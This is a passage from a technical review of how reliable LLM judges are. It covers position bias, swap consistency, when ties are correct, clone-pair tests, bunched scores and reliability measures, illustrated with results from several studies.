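| Ministral-3-14B | CLEAR | 84% | 14% | 2% | 0.788 |
| Ministral-3-14B | ASAP | 83% | 0% | 17% | 0.690 |
| Gemma-3-4B | CLEAR | 22% | 78% | 0% | 0.676 |
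| Gemma-3-4B | ASAP | 34% | 66% | 0% | 0.668 |

Ministral-3-14B has almost the same swap consistency on both sets, but it favors the first slot on one and the second slot on the other. GPT-5.4-mini reverses in the same way. According to Bellibatlu and colleagues, Shi and colleagues showed that position bias is a stable property of each model. These reversals suggest that the direction of the bias also depends on the task or the prompt. An evaluator who pooled equal numbers of pairs from the two sets might find GPT-5.4-mini's flips fairly balanced, since 43% of them would favor the first slot.

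### How a biased judge can still produce a good ranking

A judge with low swap consistency can still produce a useful ranking. On CLEAR, Gemma-3-4B picks the same text in both orders on only 22% of pairs, and all of its flips favor the first slot. Choosing at random would give 50% consistency but a worthless ranking. Gemma-3-4B's ranking has a correlation of 0.676 with the human ranking, which is not significantly worse than the 0.691 reached by GPT-5.4-nano, a judge that is consistent on 78% of pairs.

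Suppose five answers have true qualities of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a judge adds 2.5 points to whichever answer comes first. The judge picks the better answer in both orders only when the two differ by at least 3 points. Otherwise it picks whichever answer comes first. Only three of the ten pairs have a large enough gap (5 against 1, 5 against 2, and 4 against 1), so the judge's swap consistency is 30%.

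If the evaluator counts the other seven pairs as ties, answer 5 has two wins, answer 4 has one win, answer 3 has no wins or losses, answer 2 has one loss, and answer 1 has two losses, which is the right ranking. With a bonus of 3.5 points, the judge is consistent only on 5 against 1, and the three middle answers tie. With a bonus above 4 points, it becomes the always-first judge, and all five answers tie.

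Gemma-3-4B behaves roughly like the judge in this example. Its swap consistency is 9% on the quarter of CLEAR pairs with the smallest difference in human ratings and 46% on the quarter with the largest. *Pair Difficulty Matters* concludes that the pairs with large differences supply enough information for a fair ranking, although the model cannot rank the texts in the middle.

The study explains the result with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise verdicts into a ranking. The model gives each text a strength θ, and the probability that text X beats text Y is

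P(X beats Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_X − θ_Y)).

If the strengths differ by 0.1, the stronger text should win 52.5% of the time, so a verdict for the weaker text is hardly surprising. If they differ by 3, the stronger text should win 95% of the time. The gap in strength equals the log-odds that the stronger text wins, and it determines how strongly a reversed verdict counts against the true ranking. Flips on close pairs therefore matter little to the ranking. But swap consistency gives every pair the same weight, so a judge can lose most of its score on pairs that barely affect the ranking.

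A simulation in the same study varied where simulated judges erred while holding their agreement with simulated human verdicts at exactly 60% of pairs. Some judges spread their errors evenly, while others erred mainly on distant pairs. The more the errors were concentrated on distant pairs, the worse the ranking became.

### Limits of the close-pair argument

The evidence from real judges is more limited. Six models on two sets of texts give twelve data points, which are not fully independent because each model appears twice and the six come from three families. Consistency on distant pairs correlated with ranking quality at 0.90. The correlation was 0.56 for all pairs and 0.25 for close pairs, and neither was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

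*Pair Difficulty Matters* goes too far in inferring that overall consistency is too noisy to use when selecting a judge. Twelve points are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, and a true correlation of 0.56 would be useful to someone with no gold labels. The finding about distant pairs is stronger but harder to apply, because an evaluator needs some independent idea of quality to know which pairs are distant.

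The study's conclusions also may not carry over to question answering or to leaderboards. It used reading passages and school essays, which vary widely in quality, because they came with human ratings of individual texts. When the best current models compete, most pairs are close, and on close pairs Gemma-3-4B almost always picks the first slot. The same problem arises when a judge must pick the best of several answers from one model, because a ranking that separates good texts from bad ones is of little use when all the candidates are good.

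The argument also doesn't make it safe to show each pair in only one order. It treats flips as noise that averages out over many comparisons, but a slot preference is systematic and cancels only if each answer's appearances are balanced between the two slots. Suppose the judge with the 2.5-point bonus sees each of the ten pairs once, always with the worse answer first. Every answer then wins exactly twice, so the results give no ranking, even though the same judge could have produced a perfect one.

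### Why slot preference can look like insensitivity

Omitting position also distorts statistical models that estimate a judge's sensitivity, meaning how strongly its verdicts respond to real differences in quality. *OSCAR* (2026) warns that without position, such a model makes a slot-biased judge look insensitive.

A modified Bradley-Terry model shows why. Let d be the quality of the first answer minus that of the second, and let b be the judge's bonus for the first slot. The probability that it chooses the first answer is

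P(first) = 1 / (1 + e^−(d + b)).

With a strong bonus, b = 3, and a pair in which one answer is better by 2, the judge picks the better answer 99% of the time when it comes first but only 27% of the time when it comes second. The average over both orders is 63%, compared with 88% for a judge with the same sensitivity and no bonus.

A model without b would estimate from the 63% that the judge perceives a difference of only about 0.54 between the answers, roughly a quarter of the true value. A model with b can estimate both the judge's sensitivity and its slot preference, as long as the data contain both orders. The always-first judge would still show no sensitivity in this model. Including position therefore distinguishes a biased but sensitive judge from one with no sensitivity, which swap consistency alone cannot do reliably.

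A judge that favors one slot but doesn't always pick it can still be useful if the evaluator runs every comparison in both orders, although pairs whose preferred response changes with the order yield no preference. Running both orders doesn't help with a judge that always picks the first response, because its preference changes on every pair and the extra verdicts add no information.

### How to detect a constant verdict

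The most reliable check is to run every pair in both orders and translate each letter back into the answer it stood for. Without ties, every pair then falls into one of four groups: X wins twice, Y wins twice, the first slot wins twice, or the second slot wins twice. The last two counts show which slot the judge favored when its choice flipped, and an evaluator should report them separately for each task. Ties, if possible, and unreadable outputs each need their own count. Unreadable outputs caused the strangest figure in JudgeSense.

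If each pair is judged only once, a tester can assign the slots at random and count how often the first slot wins. An unbiased judge that always names a winner should choose the first slot about half the time, whichever answers are better. Over 1,000 different pairs, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so a share of 55% would be unlikely to arise by chance. This check can detect an overall preference without extra runs, but it cannot identify the affected pairs, and opposite preferences on different tasks can cancel out.

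For tasks without slots, the evaluator can compare the mix of the judge's labels with the mix of correct labels, if known. It also helps to calculate what a judge that always gives the same answer would score before testing any real one. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend that designers first "report what nothing scores on it", meaning the score of a rule that involves no judgment. They found that always answering A gets 50% on their rebuilt pairwise tasks, and that picking the longer answer gets 48% on relevance and 51% on preference. On the first version of the tasks, always answering A would have earned a perfect score, which would have revealed the flaw before any model judged a pair.

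## Judges that declare ties

Always picking the first slot is a fault in a judge, but declaring a tie may be correct. Two answers can be equally good, or so close that choosing between them would be guesswork. A high tie rate may also mean that the judge fails to detect real differences, or that it was instructed to ignore small ones. The tie rate alone does not distinguish these cases, and some of it comes from the evaluator rather than the judge.

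### What sets the tie rate

A judge can declare a tie only if the prompt allows one, and the prompt's wording affects how readily the judge does so. A prompt that requires one answer to be substantially better before the judge names a winner should produce many more ties than a prompt that reserves them for indistinguishable answers.

Evaluators also add ties that the judge never declared. The MT-Bench rule counts every reversal as a tie. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, the prompt for the reading passages asks only which text is easier for students. Gemma-3-4B reversed its verdict on 78% of those pairs, so the rule would give it a 78% tie rate.

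Unreadable outputs can also be counted as ties. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) tested the judge Devstral Small 2, which broke the required output format by wrapping many of its verdicts in formatting marks. On comparisons with a known better answer, 166 of its 204 verdicts were unreadable under a neutral instruction and 23 under a stricter one. The researchers kept unreadable outputs in a separate category and published no scores for this judge. Counting these outputs as ties would have given a tie rate of at least 81% under the neutral instruction, although the cause was formatting rather than indecision.

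### A cautious threshold or poor resolution

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint sounds and lights, separates two reasons for a tie. Suppose a judge perceives the difference between two answers with some random error. It names a winner only if the perceived difference exceeds a threshold τ, and otherwise declares a tie. Let d be the true difference, with d and τ both measured in standard deviations of the error. Then

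P(correct) = Φ(d − τ)

P(wrong) = Φ(−d − τ)

and the remaining verdicts are ties. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For a given pair of answers, a judge with better resolution has a larger d, because its error is smaller. The threshold is a separate matter, since a judge with excellent resolution may still demand a large difference before it commits itself.

| Judge | d | τ | Correct | Tie | Wrong | Correct when it names a winner |
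|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good resolution, no threshold | 1 | 0 | 84% | 0% | 16% | 84% |
| Good resolution, cautious | 1 | 1 | 50% | 48% | 2% | 96% |
| Poor resolution, no threshold | 0.25 | 0 | 60% | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| Poor resolution, moderate threshold | 0.25 | 0.66 | 34% | 48% | 18% | 65% |

Two of these judges declare ties on 48% of pairs, one because it is cautious and the other because it has poor resolution. The cautious judge is right 96% of the time when it names a winner, and instructing it to always pick one would raise its share of correct verdicts from 50% to 84%. The same instruction would bring the other judge only to 60%, little better than guessing.

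A low threshold also causes errors. If two answers are equal, d is zero and naming either one the winner is a mistake. A judge with no threshold makes that mistake every time, while a judge with a threshold of 1 makes it 32% of the time. Measuring both kinds of error requires pairs where a tie is right and pairs where it is wrong.

### The dark current study

Usami and colleagues use the term "dark current" for a judge's tendency to name a winner when nothing distinguishes the answers. In a light sensor, dark current is the current that flows when no light reaches the sensor. They measured the judge's tendency with pairs of identical answers, called clone pairs, and compared it with the judge's success on signal pairs, in which one answer is known to be better.

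Their main experiment used 102 tasks, drawn equally from six subsets of RewardBench 2, the labelled benchmark that Feng and colleagues used to check SAGE. For each task, the judge compared two copies of the preferred answer (a clone pair), then compared the preferred answer with a rejected one of similar length (a signal pair) in both orders. The judge did this under two instructions. Under the neutral instruction, it was to select the better response, or a tie if the two were substantially equivalent. Under the strict instruction, it was to name a winner only for a "material quality advantage" and declare a tie when the evidence was insufficient.

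A judge had to reach two marks under each instruction:

- **Clones:** with 95% confidence, the judge fails to tie on no more than 5% of clone pairs.
- **Usefulness:** with 95% confidence, it picks the better answer in at least 75% of signal comparisons. Ties, wrong choices and unreadable outputs all count as failures.

A judge that always declares a tie can't reach the pass mark on both the clones and the signal pairs, and neither can a judge that always picks the first slot. The judge that always ties gets a perfect score on the clones but zero on the signal pairs, while the one that always picks the first slot fails on every clone and gets 50% of the signal pairs right.

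Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.6, the two judges in the main experiment, made no mistakes on the clones under either instruction. That does not prove that their error rate is zero. If a judge names a winner on a share p of clones, the probability of seeing no such error in 102 independent trials is (1 − p)¹⁰². This equals 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/102) = 0.029.

If the judge's true error rate were above 2.9%, it would get through 102 clones without an error less than one time in twenty. The result therefore rules out rates above 2.9% at 95% confidence, provided that the tasks resemble those the judge will meet. To rule out rates above 5%, 59 clones without an error would have been enough.

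The results were different for the signal pairs. The table also includes Qwen3.8 and gpt-oss-120b, two judges that Usami and colleagues later ran on the same tasks. Each row covers 204 signal comparisons, two for each task.

| Judge | Instruction | Clone errors | Correct | Tie | Wrong | Unreadable | Passed both marks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Neutral | 0 | 168 | 1 | 35 | 0 | Yes |
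| Qwen2.5-32B | Strict | 0 | 120 | 67 | 16 | 1 | No |
| Qwen3.6 | Neutral | 0 | 178 | 3 | 23 | 0 | Yes |
| Qwen3.6 | Strict | 0 | 162 | 14 | 28 | 0 | No |
| Qwen3.8 | Neutral | 0 | 185 | 1 | 18 | 0 | Yes |
| Qwen3.8 | Strict | 0 | 183 | 2 | 19 | 0 | Yes |
| gpt-oss-120b | Neutral | 2 | 182 | 12 | 10 | 0 | No |
| gpt-oss-120b | Strict | 0 | 177 | 15 | 12 | 0 | Yes |

The strict instruction lowered Qwen2.5-32B's success rate from 82% to 59%. Testing only clones would have shown no difference between the two instructions, because both gave a perfect result. Qwen3.6 narrowly missed the usefulness mark under the strict instruction, where it was right 79% of the time but the lower confidence limit was 74.5%. Usami and colleagues treat this as a reason not to certify the judge, rather than as evidence that it is useless.

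Under the strict instruction, Qwen2.5-32B's extra ties fell somewhat more often than chance on cases where the judge was likely to be wrong. The strict instruction produced 48 fewer correct verdicts and 19 fewer wrong ones than the neutral instruction, whereas replacing the same number of verdicts with ties at random would have removed about 55 correct ones and 12 wrong ones. The judge still lost about five correct verdicts for every two wrong ones it avoided.

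### Did only the threshold move?

Qwen2.5-32B's threshold seems at first to have risen under the strict instruction. Fitting the simple model above to the totals in the table gives a threshold of 0.01 under the neutral instruction and 0.60 under the strict one. Its resolution changes much less, from 0.94 to 0.82.

The first version of the study claimed outright that prompting changes the threshold but not the resolution. Its evidence came from artificial answers to ten tasks. Each task had five required elements, and the answers contained none of them, the first one, the first two, and so on up to all five. Each answer included all the elements of the ones before it, so it was clear which of any two was better, and the number of extra elements measured the gap. The tasks also had pairs of answers that contained the same elements in different words.

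Judges differed widely on the ladder under the standard instruction. Llama-3.1-8B often named a winner when the two answers were identical or empty, and its preferences between reworded answers tended to depend on which slot each answer was in. Qwen2.5-32B avoided both faults almost entirely. Under a strict instruction, Qwen stopped naming winners between reworded answers. It also declared ties on many pairs that differed by one element, but it still detected differences of five elements. A higher threshold should have this effect, because it hides small differences but not large ones.

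Usami and colleagues withdrew the claim in the revised study. They had tried the strict instruction on only one judge and on gaps of zero, one and five elements. Three gap sizes were too few to plot how the chance of detecting a gap changes with its size, and without that curve they could not show that resolution had stayed the same.

The effect of answer order in the benchmark results gives another reason for doubt. Under the neutral instruction, Qwen2.5-32B was right on 89 of 102 tasks in one order and 79 in the other. Under the strict instruction, it was right on 47 and 73. A higher threshold alone should have reduced success by much more similar amounts in both orders. Instead, the judge lost 42 tasks in the order where it had done better and 6 in the other. The instruction seems to have changed how the judge handled position, although the experiment cannot fully rule out effects from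 the sequence of requests or changes in the server.

Qwen3.6's results also do not support the idea that the judge merely became more cautious under the strict instruction. A higher threshold can turn wrong verdicts into ties but cannot create new wrong verdicts, yet Qwen3.6 made 28 wrong choices under the strict instruction and 23 under the neutral one. The increase of five could be due to chance.

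Rewriting a prompt to get fewer reversals may also change the judge's underlying ability, so the rewritten prompt needs its own test on signal pairs.

### Judges that tie when they should

Three of the four later results on the 102 tasks passed both marks. The fourth, from gpt-oss-120b under the neutral instruction, did not, because the judge named a winner on two clones. Its error rate was only 2%, but the upper confidence limit was 6.0%, just above the mark. More clones might have shown that its true rate was acceptable. The strict instruction reduced the newer judges' correct verdicts only slightly, by two for Qwen3.8 and five for gpt-oss-120b.

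Clones are the easiest ties to recognize, because a judge only has to detect that two texts are identical. Equally good answers usually differ in wording, and a judge that handles clones perfectly may still prefer one such answer over another. Usami and colleagues collected 51 pairs of different answers that might be equivalent, but no human raters confirmed that they were, so the pairs produced no results.

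They turned to computer code, where software can verify that two programs are equivalent. For each of 96 small programming problems, they prepared a correct program, a second correct program written differently, and a faulty one. They checked the programs on every permitted input, 51,960 in all. Three judges (Qwen3.8, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron) then compared the programs under both instructions. Every judge declared a tie on all 96 pairs of equivalent programs, in both orders. The judges also picked the correct program over the faulty one almost every time. Qwen3.8 did so in 96% of comparisons under the neutral instruction and 95% under the strict one, while gpt-oss-120b made no errors under either.

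This is good evidence that a judge can declare a tie because two answers are equivalent, not just to avoid choosing. However, the problems were simple and came from only eight templates. Equivalence is also much clearer in code than in, for example, letters of condolence.

Even on code, the tie rate depended on what else was in the prompt. In a follow-up with 32 problems, the prompt sometimes included a third program that could not win. Under the neutral instruction, Qwen3.8 declared a tie in every comparison of equivalent programs without the third program, but in only 86% with it. Its success on the faulty programs also rose, from 92% to 98%. A lower threshold for picking a winner would explain both changes, but the third program may also have supplied useful information, because it was a correct alternative in the comparisons where success rose.

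A judge that passes on average can still be unreliable for a particular kind of task. In a larger test, Qwen3.5-35B judged 485 further tasks from RewardBench 2, made no errors on the clones, and passed the usefulness mark under both instructions. It was right in 86% of signal comparisons under the neutral instruction and 80% under the strict one. But in the subset on following precise instructions, it was right in 91 of 154 comparisons (59%) under the neutral instruction and only 58 (38%) under the strict one.

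### Ties in TrustJudge

Ties also account for most of the transitivity violations in *TrustJudge*, a study that appeared in September 2025 and at a conference in 2026. The study defines two kinds of violation. In a circular inconsistency, X beats Y and Y beats Z, but X does not beat Z. The name is slightly misleading, because it covers ties between X and Z as well as true cycles, in which Z beats X. In an inequality inconsistency, X ties with Y and Y ties with Z, but X and Z do not tie.

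*Pair Difficulty Matters* cites a range of 85% to 90% for the share of violations driven by ties. The range comes from a chart of two judges in *TrustJudge*, where inequality inconsistencies made up 84.6% of violations for Llama-3.1-8B and 89.9% for Llama-3.1-70B. The citation is accurate, but both judges belong to the same model family. The range may also understate the role of ties, since some of the remaining violations could consist of two wins and a tie.

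The judge did not necessarily declare these ties, because the study's baseline compares each pair in both orders and records a tie whenever the two verdicts differ. Some of the violations attributed to ties are therefore probably reversals. *Pair Difficulty Matters* also treats reversals as ties, and it found no measurable share of true cycles in any of its twelve combinations of judge and text collection. Triples with two ties and a win made up between 3.6% and 29.3% of all triples, and the overall violation rate closely followed the reversal rate, with a correlation of 0.93.

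Counting only true cycles gives a much lower rate. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* found them in 0.8% to 4.1% of triples when four judges compared the coherence of summaries. The baseline judges in *TrustJudge* had violations in 7% to 32% of groups of four answers. The definitions, tasks and group sizes all differ, so these figures do not show that the *TrustJudge* baselines were less reliable.

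*Pair Difficulty Matters* points out that a violation with two ties may not be an error, because a judge that cannot decide between close texts may still judge distant ones correctly.

*TrustJudge* instead treats the ties as lost information and tries to recover it. A language model assigns a probability to each possible verdict before it outputs one. The method adds the probabilities from both orders and chooses the verdict with the highest total:

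m(k) = p₁(k) + p₂(−k),

where k is 1 for X, −1 for Y and 0 for a tie. The minus sign translates the second verdict back after the swap. Suppose the judge gives X a probability of 0.7 and Y 0.2 when X comes first, then X 0.4 and Y 0.5 when Y comes first. The two verdicts contradict each other, so the baseline records a tie. The new method chooses X, with a total of 1.1 against 0.7 for Y and 0.2 for a tie.

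| Judge | Groups of four with a violation, before | After | Match with human-checked verdicts, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.4% | 8.1% | 72.1% | 78.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.3% | 3.8% | 75.7% | 81.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.2% | 1.9% | 80.4% | 81.6% |
| GPT-4o | 11.7% | 2.8% | 78.7% | 81.5% |

Violations fell by roughly three quarters or more, and accuracy rose. The accuracy gain is weaker evidence than it seems, because the study counts a tie as wrong when the reference verdict names a winner. Breaking ties with a coin flip would therefore also have raised accuracy. For Llama-3.1-70B, breaking ties at random on 2.4% of pairs would have produced the published gain on average.

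The fall in violations is harder to explain by chance. Coin flips among several tied answers would create new cycles, so the probabilities must contain a fairly stable preference. That preference may not be for quality, since a slight but steady bias toward longer answers would break ties just as consistently.

The study also measures conflicts between pointwise and pairwise judging. A pair counts as a conflict if the answer with the higher score fails to win the direct comparison, or if two answers with equal scores do not tie. *TrustJudge* attributes the conflicts to the five-point scale, which gives the same score to answers that the judge can tell apart. It instead asks the judge for a score out of 100 and averages the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. Conflicts fell from 23.3% to 14.9% of pairs for Llama-3.1-70B and from 28.0% to 22.6% for GPT-4o.

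### When a tie is the right verdict

Removing ties improves a judge only when one answer is better. RewardBench 2 has a subset called Ties for questions with several correct answers. If a user asks for a color of the rainbow, "red" and "blue" are equally good, and a judge that consistently prefers "red" reports a difference that doesn't exist. It would still pass the swap test and the retest. In the dark current study, each signal pair from this subset contained an accepted answer and a rejected one, so a tie was still a miss.

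The ambiguity that Guerdan and colleagues describe in rating tasks is another reason for a judge not to pick a winner. One user may want a brief answer and another a thorough one, and the prompt may not show which kind of user wrote it. Declaring a tie is then more honest than choosing arbitrarily, but a tie usually means that the answers are equal, and here each is better for a different reader. A judge that could report the two cases separately would be more useful.

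Human labels do not always settle whether a tie is correct. In 28% of the student essay pairs used in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, both essays had the same human score on a six-point scale. Five of the six judges picked the same essay in both orders on 62% to 78% of those pairs. They may have responded to irrelevant features or detected real differences too small for the scale to record. Like a judge's tie, equal human scores may reflect coarse scoring rather than equal quality.

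### What a tie costs

How cautious a judge should be depends on what happens after a tie. Usami and colleagues express this as an expected loss. Let π be the share of comparisons that are clones. The symbols λ_C, λ_W, λ_T and λ_I stand for the costs of naming a winner between clones, choosing the worse answer, declaring a tie on a signal pair, and giving an unreadable output. The loss is

R = π[λ_C · P(winner on a clone) + λ_I · P(unreadable on a clone)] + (1 − π)[λ_W · P(wrong) + λ_T · P(tie) + λ_I · P(unreadable)],

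where the probabilities in the second bracket refer to signal pairs. Qwen2.5-32B made no errors on clones under either instruction, so only the second bracket matters when comparing the two. Setting the cost of a wrong choice and of an unreadable output to 1 gives the following losses per 100 signal comparisons.

| Cost of a tie | Neutral instruction | Strict instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17.2 | 11.6 |
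| 0.25 | 17.3 | 16.5 |
| 0.5 | 17.4 | 24.8 |
| 1 | 17.6 | 41.2 |

The strict instruction is better only if the loss from a tie is less than about 27% of the loss from a wrong choice. That may be true when a tie sends the pair to a human expert and a wrong choice would go straight into a scientific conclusion. When the system must pick one answer immediately, the neutral instruction has the lower loss, because breaking ties at random picks the worse answer half the time, which gives a tie half the loss of a wrong choice.

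The strict instruction had no such benefit for the other three judges on the 102 tasks. It produced more ties and slightly more wrong choices on signal pairs, so its loss there was higher whatever the penalty for a tie. It did remove gpt-oss-120b's two errors on clones, but clones would have to be common, or errors on them heavily penalized, to offset the extra loss on signal pairs. Most of these differences are only a few verdicts, so another set of tasks could reverse them.

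The formula probably undervalues caution, because it rewards ties only on identical answers. Real comparisons rarely involve identical answers, but they often involve different answers of about the same quality. Usami and colleagues extend the formula with a term for such pairs, but it requires the rate at which the judge names a winner between them, which they could not estimate for ordinary text without human labels. If that rate were high under the neutral instruction and low under the strict one, a judge that seems to declare too many ties on signal pairs could still be the better choice for comparing closely matched models.

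## Judges that give middling scores

A pointwise judge can avoid choosing between answers by giving most of them the same score, even if it never declares a tie. It will usually repeat those scores when asked again. The shared score can be anywhere on the scale. A judge that gives nearly every answer 85 out of 100 conveys as little as one that gives nearly every answer 3 out of 5.

### Why bunched scores are easy to repeat

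Suppose a judge makes an internal estimate of each answer's quality and rounds it to a whole number from 1 to 5. For the three answers about the egg, its estimates average 3.2 for X, 3.0 for Y and 2.8 for Z, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs. All three answers almost always get a 3, and the judge repeats its score for each one at least 99.7% of the time.

If the judge reported one decimal place instead, it would repeat the exact score only about 27% of the time, but it would score X above Y in 85% of runs, tie them in 11% and reverse them in 4%. Rounding to whole numbers removes both the noise and the differences between the answers, and a retest shows only that the noise is gone.

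A judge can even pass a retest when its scores contain nothing except noise. Take a judge that ignores the answers and always gives a 3, except for a 4 at random on 2% of occasions. By the same calculation as for the judge that says YES at random, two runs match with probability

0.98² + 0.02² = 0.961.

Yet the correlation between the two runs is zero. An answer that got a 4 in the first run is no more likely than any other to get a 4 in the second.

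### Reliability as a share of variance

Test designers measure this kind of failure with reliability, the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the items. Let T be the average score that a judge would give an answer over many runs, and let E be the random error in a single run. Then

reliability = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E)).

If the errors in two runs are independent and equally large, this ratio equals the correlation between the runs.

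The table compares the two empty judges with an informative judge, whose scores depend on the answers. The informative judge scores equal numbers of answers that deserve a 2, a 3 and a 4. It gives the deserved score 80% of the time, a score one point too high 10% of the time, and a score one point too low 10% of the time.

| Judge | Exact agreement between runs | Var(T) | Var(E) | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
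| Informative but noisy | 66% | 0.667 | 0.200 | 0.77 |
| Gives 3, with a random 4 on 2% of occasions | 96.1% | 0 | 0.0196 | 0 |
| Always gives 3 | 100% | 0 | 0 | Undefined |

Exact agreement ranks the judges in the wrong order. The second judge has zero reliability because all of its variance is error. For the judge that always gives 3, the reliability formula divides zero by zero, so an evaluator should report that the scores never varied.

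High reliability doesn't prove that the judge is measuring quality, because a steady preference for longer answers also counts toward Var(T).

Psychologists have described similar faults in human raters. Central-tendency error is the habit of avoiding the ends of the scale, and range restriction means that the ratings cover only a narrow part of it. Range restriction can also refer to the items, when a sample contains little real variation, which lowers reliability even if the rater hasn't changed. If the answers in the first row of the table were half as spread out and the errors stayed the same size, Var(T) would fall to a quarter of its value and reliability would drop from 0.77 to 0.45. Low reliability may therefore reflect a poor judge or a set of very similar answers.

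### A hundred-point scale with about 20 scores in use

A judge given a fine scale may use only a few of its values. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 scored answers to 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts on a scale from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 distinct values. Each prompt had four answers, all from Llama models, and the judge's task was to find the best one. GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in 66.5% of pairs, whereas the reference scores supplied with the data tied in only 16.1%. At least two answers shared the highest score in 99% of cases, so the final choice was usually random.

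The study measures recovery, which is 0% for choosing at random and 100% for always choosing the best answer. GPT-5 scored 21.0%. It picked the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, compared with the 25% expected from choosing at random among four answers.

The study attributes the ties to the 20 values, but that can't be the whole explanation. If a judge spread its scores evenly over 20 values, two unrelated scores would match only 5% of the time. A tie rate of 66.5% is closer to what we would expect from an effective 1.5 equally common scores (1/0.665 ≈ 1.5). The main problem is that the judge gave answers to the same prompt the same few scores.

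Some of these ties were probably correct, because two of the four answers came from the same model with the same instructions. But that pair makes up one sixth of all comparisons, so even if GPT-5 tied it every time, it must have tied about 60% of the others.

Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores, which helps to explain why the scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Reliability calculated over all the answers at once can likewise overstate how reliably a judge chooses among answers to the same prompt. If random error made up 13% of the total variance, overall reliability would be 0.87. But only 26% of the variance is within prompts, so error would make up half of that and reliability within a prompt would be 0.50.

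Five other judges scored answers to a sample of 500 prompts from the same data:

| Judge | Pairs with equal scores | Correct when scores differ | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 24.8% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.7% | 77.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 57.8% | 74.8% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.2% | 66.4% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.7% | 60.4% | 18.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4 was right slightly more often than GPT-5.2 when it gave the two answers different scores, but it tied more than twice as many pairs and recovered much less. Ties don't explain all the differences in recovery. Gemini 2.5 Flash tied fewer pairs than Claude but recovered only half as much, because it was wrong more often when it scored the answers differently.

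### The more repeatable of two local judges

Choosing a judge for its repeatability can also mean choosing the wrong one. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) compared two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, as judges of 300 answers written by GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards. Each judge gave every answer three scores out of 100, and nine people scored the same answers.

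LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times to 97.3% of answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. But LLaMA's scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the average human score, compared with 0.340 for Qwen. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so the difference may be due to chance. Their errors differed more clearly, with LLaMA off by 27.7 points on average and Qwen by 18.6, mostly because LLaMA scored the answers 23 points too high.

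Bunched scores could explain why LLaMA was so repeatable, but Tiwari does not report the spread of the judges' scores. A low temperature would also make the scores repeat, and Tiwari does not report the temperature either. LLaMA's scores correlated with Qwen's at 0.53, so they were not just noise around a constant.

The published figures hint that LLaMA scored in coarse steps. Only 8 of its 300 answers received different scores across the three runs, yet the average standard deviation over all 300 was 0.277. The other 292 answers had a standard deviation of zero, so the 8 must have averaged about 10 points each. If two of the three runs agreed, the other was typically about 22 points away. The same calculation gives about 11 points for Qwen, whose scores changed on 23 answers. The instructions described five bands of about 20 points each, so LLaMA may have given one typical score per band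 and occasionally jumped to the next. Eight answers are too few to be sure, and a few very large jumps would give the same average.

The human scores also warrant some caution, because the nine raters' average pairwise correlation was 0.967, which is surprisingly high given how often people disagree about open-ended answers.

### Stable under rewording but poor at telling answers apart

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, can separate a judge's stability from its ability to distinguish answers. On an exam, the method estimates each student's ability and how well each question separates strong students from weak ones. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) treats the answers as the students and four versions of the judge's prompt as the exam questions: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks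 and one with a few synonyms.

Let θⱼ be the estimated quality of answer j. The probability that the judge gives it a score of at least k under prompt version p is

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^−αₚ(θⱼ − βₚₖ)).

The threshold βₚₖ is the quality at which the judge is equally likely to score above or below that mark. The parameter αₚ measures how sharply the version separates better answers from worse ones.

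Choi and colleagues derive two measures from this model. For prompt consistency, they first take the answers that received the same score and measure how widely their estimated qualities vary. They average this over the scores, then compare the averages for the four prompt versions. The measure, C_V, is the standard deviation of those averages divided by their mean. Lower is better, and they accept values up to 0.10. The second measure, marginal reliability, is a variance ratio like the one above:

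ρ = Var(θ̂) / (Var(θ̂) + average uncertainty in θ),

where θ̂ is the best estimate of an answer's quality and the uncertainty is also a variance. Choi and colleagues require at least 0.70.

A low C_V shows that the four prompt versions sort the answers about equally tightly, but all four may sort them loosely. Some judges therefore pass on C_V and fail on ρ, as in the first three rows of the table. The other two rows are for comparison.

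| Judge | What it rated | C_V | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Factual consistency of summaries | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-235B | Factual consistency of summaries | 0.08 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-30B | Whether a dialogue reply is understandable | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | Factual consistency of summaries | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Whether a generated image fits its instructions | 1.32 | 0.94 |

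Gemini 2.5 Flash's low reliability on the summaries can't be due only to the summaries being too similar, because GPT-4o rated the same ones and reached 0.91. For understandability, the scale is a more likely cause. The judges could only answer 0 or 1, and all seven had a reliability between 0.34 and 0.53. The last row has the opposite problem, since its ratings separate the images well but depend heavily on small changes to the prompt.

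The prompts may have affected how the judges used the scale. The printed prompt for summaries asks for a rating from 1 to 3 in one line and from 1 to 5 in another. A judge that followed the 1-to-3 instruction would never give a 4 or 5.

If a judge gave every answer the same score, ρ would be close to zero because the ratings would not reduce the model's uncertainty about any answer. C_V would be undefined because its formula divides by the number of different scores used minus one, which would be zero.

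### Comparing the answers directly

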